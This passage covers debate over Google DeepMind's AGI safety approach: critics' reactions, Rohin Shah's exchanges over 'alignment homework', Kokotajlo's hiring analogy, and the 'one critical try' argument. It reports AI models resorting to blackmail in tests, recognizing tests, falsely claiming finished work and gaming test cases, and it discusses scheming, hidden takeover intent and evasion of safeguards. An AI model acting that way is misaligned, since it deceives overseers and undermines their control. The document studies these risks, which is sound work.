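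The authors hope to combine all this into safety cases for AGI. A developer might argue that an AI is unable to cause severe harm, that its supervisors would catch it, that training gave it the right incentives, or that researchers understand its workings well enough to trust it. Mowshowitz loved the idea but had "no idea how to actually create one". He expected the argument from inability to fail soon, and would trust supervision only if the supervisor were far enough ahead of the AI. Such a supervisor would then need its own safety case.

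He also thought the plan came down to asking future AI to do the "alignment homework" that Yudkowsky had mocked OpenAI for assigning. Google DeepMind writes that its approach is not mainly aimed at building an AI safety researcher, though developers could adapt it to do so. Still, it expects to need AI help if progress accelerates, and using one generation of AI to judge the next is circular in much the same way. Google DeepMind had moved closer to OpenAI's position than its alignment team had been in 2023.

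### Other reactions

Despite his objections, Mowshowitz praised Google for publishing its plan and reasoning in such detail, and wrote that he could not have produced the paper in a reasonable time.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 407* that little in Google DeepMind's approach surprised him. He compared it to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others might cover. But he thought the situation was bizarre. He imagined Ford announcing that its cars might become adversaries, that it could not rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people, and that this was "a long-term research challenge". Chrysler would then tell buyers that its cars had the same problem. Clark commended Google DeepMind for its honesty, and was puzzled that such statements from the whole industry did not attract more attention.

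Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that the paper was an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed", because people are far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that AGI is too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation, Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. A Google spokesperson replied that the approach can apply to more than one definition of AGI.

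A forum commenter who had read mainly the summary liked the researchers' plan, but thought safety at Google DeepMind depended less on better plans than on whether its leaders would agree to "moderately costly things". The commenter thought the same of Anthropic. Someone else suggested looking for techniques that make AI both safer and more capable, since a company is more likely to adopt those.

In its framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced governments might want to steal the weights of a model that reaches the cyber level. It still considers security beyond Level 2+ probably unwarranted, because automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage and stronger protection would slow innovation.

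## Whether the approach is a plan, and what Google DeepMind did in 2026

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, denied in a LessWrong post that the company's plan is to have AI do its "alignment homework". The post led to a long argument about what a plan is. One of Shah's replies mentions Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, and Mowshowitz quoted the exchange in *AI 157 Burn the Boats* in February 2026, so the exchange dates from the winter of 2025–26.

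### Hiring and homework

Shah compared using AI for alignment research to hiring staff. There is a lot of work to do, and he wants the most competent people he can get, including people more competent than he is. Some hires will be disruptive, and some will produce work that looks good only because their manager can't judge it. He thought these risks were more severe with AI but did not think they changed the comparison. He thought it would be very misleading to call his safety plan "to hire people and have them do the work", and that it would likewise be misleading to call it a plan to have AI do the work.

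He also pointed to the 2025 paper, in which Shah and colleagues discuss AI-driven alignment research mainly among their background assumptions. A critic might answer that none of the paper's other methods will work on very powerful AI, leaving AI-driven alignment research as the only real plan. Shah disagreed, especially about amplified oversight and interpretability. He added that a claim about Google DeepMind's plan is about what the company believes, regardless of what the critic believes.

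Mowshowitz replied that if you hire people to build you a house, hiring them was your plan, and a good one. People who talk about homework already assume that a human sets the assignment. He suspected that Shah's plan was to make a plan later. Shah answered in the comments that he had called the description misleading, not false, because it leaves out all the planning in the paper he had linked.

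Another participant treated homework as a matter of degree. AI already helps people look for signs that a model is cheating in training. Next it might invent better versions of debate that meet criteria people set, and later take on vaguer tasks, such as finding ways to train honesty. At the extreme, people would hand over the whole research process and check a little of the result. They can avoid that only if today's methods keep working however capable AI becomes, or if people continue to understand new methods well enough to direct the research. The participant doubted both assumptions.

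Shah had partly addressed this in his interview with Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He expected alignment research to be much like ordinary machine learning research, so an AI that speeds up work on capabilities should also speed up work on safety, provided the company spends the computing power on it. He saw little point in preparing for this now. He was more worried about governance, because it takes different skills and governments may not want to use AI to speed it up. So Shah expects to rely on AI a good deal if progress accelerates, though he rejects the word "homework".

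### Bad early hires

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, extended the hiring comparison. Suppose a nonprofit's new employee comes as ten thousand copies that think 50 times faster than everyone else, and the founders plan to hand the organization over to such employees one day. The founders put some of the copies in human resources. If these turn out badly, they will hire more employees like themselves, change the culture, and eventually push the founders out. One early mistake can then spoil all later hiring, because the department that should have caught it has itself gone wrong.

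Kokotajlo then described Anthropic's Claude models as if they were these employees. They sometimes fail tests of character, for instance by resorting to blackmail, and new recruits increasingly recognize the tests. Now and then they claim to have finished work they haven't, or find the test cases for an assignment and write code that passes them without solving the problem. The founders keep hiring them because they are fast and useful, and feel reassured as the scores improve. The founders' friends outside the organization still worry about the much smarter employees of two years from now.

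Shah answered that people do these things too. Job candidates prepare for interviews, employees mislead their managers, and senior staff flatter the boss. He thought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was already in a position much like the founders'. If these were the only problems with AI-driven alignment research, Shah would be optimistic enough to work on something else, because developers can control an AI in far more ways than an employer can control a person. But he agreed that the evidence so far should not reassure anyone much about scheming, since today's models are not capable enough for a real test.

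Mowshowitz thought people would be in a lot of trouble if such AIs were only about as aligned as a random senior manager at Google. Shah replied that copies of a model often act very differently when they have different tasks, so he would not expect them to share a goal. That makes it less likely that ten thousand AI employees would act together. It does less to address Kokotajlo's worry about hiring, because a flawed AI that helps train its successor could pass on the flaw without coordinating with anyone.

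### A plan for superintelligence

Someone else asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. The questioner doubted that the paper's methods could handle it, and quoted the paper's sentence leaving "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work.

Shah replied that it makes no sense to "have a plan" as this community uses the phrase, and cited Christiano's 2022 answer to *AGI Ruin*. If he personally had one, he said, it might be to predict what AI will soon be able to do and what dangers that will bring, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He said this should count as a plan if having AI do the homework does. He thought the paper's defenses could scale to superintelligence, though he expected surprises. He also recalled that the "novel risks" in the quoted sentence were meant to be risks other than misalignment. If so, the paper excludes less of what worries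 Yudkowsky than it appears to, but it also excludes goal drift, which can be a form of misalignment.

The questioner expected any large, complex project to have a roadmap, and offered to bet at ten to one that projects such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project had one early on. The roadmap could be a set of core technical problems and plausible solutions to try, even if the project later discarded every solution. In Shah's experience, roadmaps suit projects of up to about ten person-years but not very large ones. The questioner wanted Google DeepMind to say openly that it had no plan for misaligned superintelligence, so that its leaders would at least know this and might use that fact to help slow the race between companies.

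Shah answered that the 2025 paper is a plan by the Apollo standard. He seems to be right, because the paper sets out core problems, such as supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors, and proposes methods for dealing with them. The questioner had not read the paper and was relying on an AI-written summary. Shah complained that nobody outside the company really seemed to care whether the plan was consistent or likely to work, though Mowshowitz had reviewed the paper at length.

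A reader who had skimmed the paper made a better objection: a plan, unlike an "approach" (the word in the paper's title), would have to cover the main ways things could go wrong. The paper does not estimate how likely amplified oversight is to fail, or explain what Google DeepMind would do if it did and whether it would then be too late for a pause. Shah agreed. He said he almost never calls the paper a plan, mostly because the AI safety community has given the word a new meaning that makes it useless. He had been objecting to the claim about homework. If someone said instead that "GDM has no plan", he would think they were being misleading, but not misinformed or wrong.

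This is very nearly what Yudkowsky wrote in TIME, and Shah, the head of the lab's AGI safety team, was willing to call it misleading but not wrong. But his concession depends on the community's demanding definition of a plan. Shah pointed out that nobody outside this community expects a plan to include an estimate of its own chance of failure. He doubted that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had covered what to do if gridlock at the United Nations prevented inspections.

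The reader checked and found that it had not. But everyone could see that if the Baruch Plan failed, the nuclear arms race would resume. The reader had little idea what Google DeepMind would do if amplified oversight failed, and asked how society could decide, without knowing that, whether to let the company go ahead.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* gives a different reason to write plans down. Krier is a co-author of Google DeepMind's paper, and *Plan A* is a detailed scenario that favors a particular outcome. Its writers admit that events will never follow it exactly, just as they did not follow the plans for the Normandy invasion. But while working on it, they often found that an idea they liked contradicted another part of the scenario, and they had to choose between them. They recommend that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do the same exercise. Shah's cycle of forecasting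 and adjusting could miss such contradictions if nobody writes out how the later steps fit together.

### Only one try

Shah expected someone to bring up what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He accepted that alignment methods must transfer from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can, but he thought this step was much smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence.

If progress is continuous, Shah is right about the step in ability. The last AI too weak to take over will be much closer to the first one that could than Gemini 3 is, so developers will have far better evidence than anyone has now. But in the interview, Shah said that although developers can roughly predict a model's capabilities from those of the previous model, how "evil" it is could change considerably, because small changes late in training can have big effects. He also acknowledged that an AI might do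 nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed. Good behavior from an AI too weak to take over is therefore limited evidence of how an AI that could take over would behave, even if the second is only slightly more capable.

Shah wants developers to test each new model before release if their safety argument depends on the model's good behavior. But he also thinks a misaligned AI can cause trouble more easily inside the company, where it has more permissions, and that testing before public release does little to prevent this. With the first AI capable of taking over, developers would have to finish testing before they used it for their own work, and the tests would have to be good enough that the AI could not recognize them as tests.

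Yudkowsky has since returned to the argument, writing that his opponents have to misinterpret the idea of having only one shot because its real impact is "so devastating to their position". Shah rejected this explanation. He said that Yudkowsky obviously agrees that learning from experiments is valuable, and that their real disagreement is over whether having only one try at the last step would by itself keep the chance of doom very high, say above 80%, even after the experiments companies are on course to do. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI appears to have commented on Google DeepMind's own plans since 2025.

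### How far ahead, and who could stop

Shah can accept an incomplete plan partly because he does not expect catastrophic misalignment by default. He told Wiblin that the arguments for it, including Yudkowsky's, show that it is plausible but not that it is likely. He agreed that developers might easily train an AI to deceive them by accident. But developers train AIs on tasks that last a month at most, so he expected an AI to learn to cheat for a high score at the end of the task. Taking over the world would be useful only to an AI with much longer-term goals. He could not rule out that training on short tasks would produce such goals, but he did not consider it the natural prediction.

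Shah took little comfort from the good behavior of current models, because his worry had always been about AI whose reasoning people cannot follow. Today's models have to write out some of their reasoning to solve hard problems, and people can read it. Shah's median guess was that reading it would remain useful for four or five years. One reader of the interview thought Shah's views should make him more pessimistic, because present alignment work may not apply to dangerous AI if that AI will be so different from today's. Another replied that Shah was not trying to solve such distant problems yet.

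According to Shah, his team usually looks three months to five years ahead, depending on the subject. It considers which problems might arise in that time and whether the company is ready for them. If it isn't, the company might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. Shah did not think the company had to know how to align a superintelligence before doing anything else.

But Shah distrusts binding commitments, because research keeps changing people's minds about what to do. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of training models on alignment research so that the models could help with it. By the time of the interview, the prevailing view was closer to the opposite, partly because that research might help a misaligned model evade safeguards. He also thinks a company can always get out of a commitment. Anthropic often used the word "commit" in the first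 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and later removed much of that language. Google avoided the word in its first Frontier Safety Framework, and Shah finds Google's statements easier to trust because it is cautious about making them.

He would prefer to have outside auditors supervise AI companies much as central banks supervise commercial banks, with enough access and time to understand the details. He was not sure this was politically possible, and suggested careful public scorecards in the meantime.

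Without commitments or auditors, little would compel Google to carry out the pause that Shah mentioned. His team can recommend against launching a model, but it has no veto and Pichai can overrule it. Shah thought the question of a veto wrongly treated the team and the company as adversaries, and saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic" about safety. He said they do care, but a model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements and improving one can interfere with others, so a company can make only a few safety changes at a time. He agreed that this makes it harder to react quickly, although filters outside the model are easier to update.

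### Events in 2026

In April 2026, outside researchers reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models was incapable of scheming. They found new problems that affected how far decision-makers could rely on the argument, and recommended what information AI developers should give reviewers. The review supports Shah's case for outside scrutiny and shows why the company's own judgment is not enough.

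Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reported in June that Google DeepMind had published a plan to limit harm from its AI agents and had acknowledged that alignment might never be fully solved.
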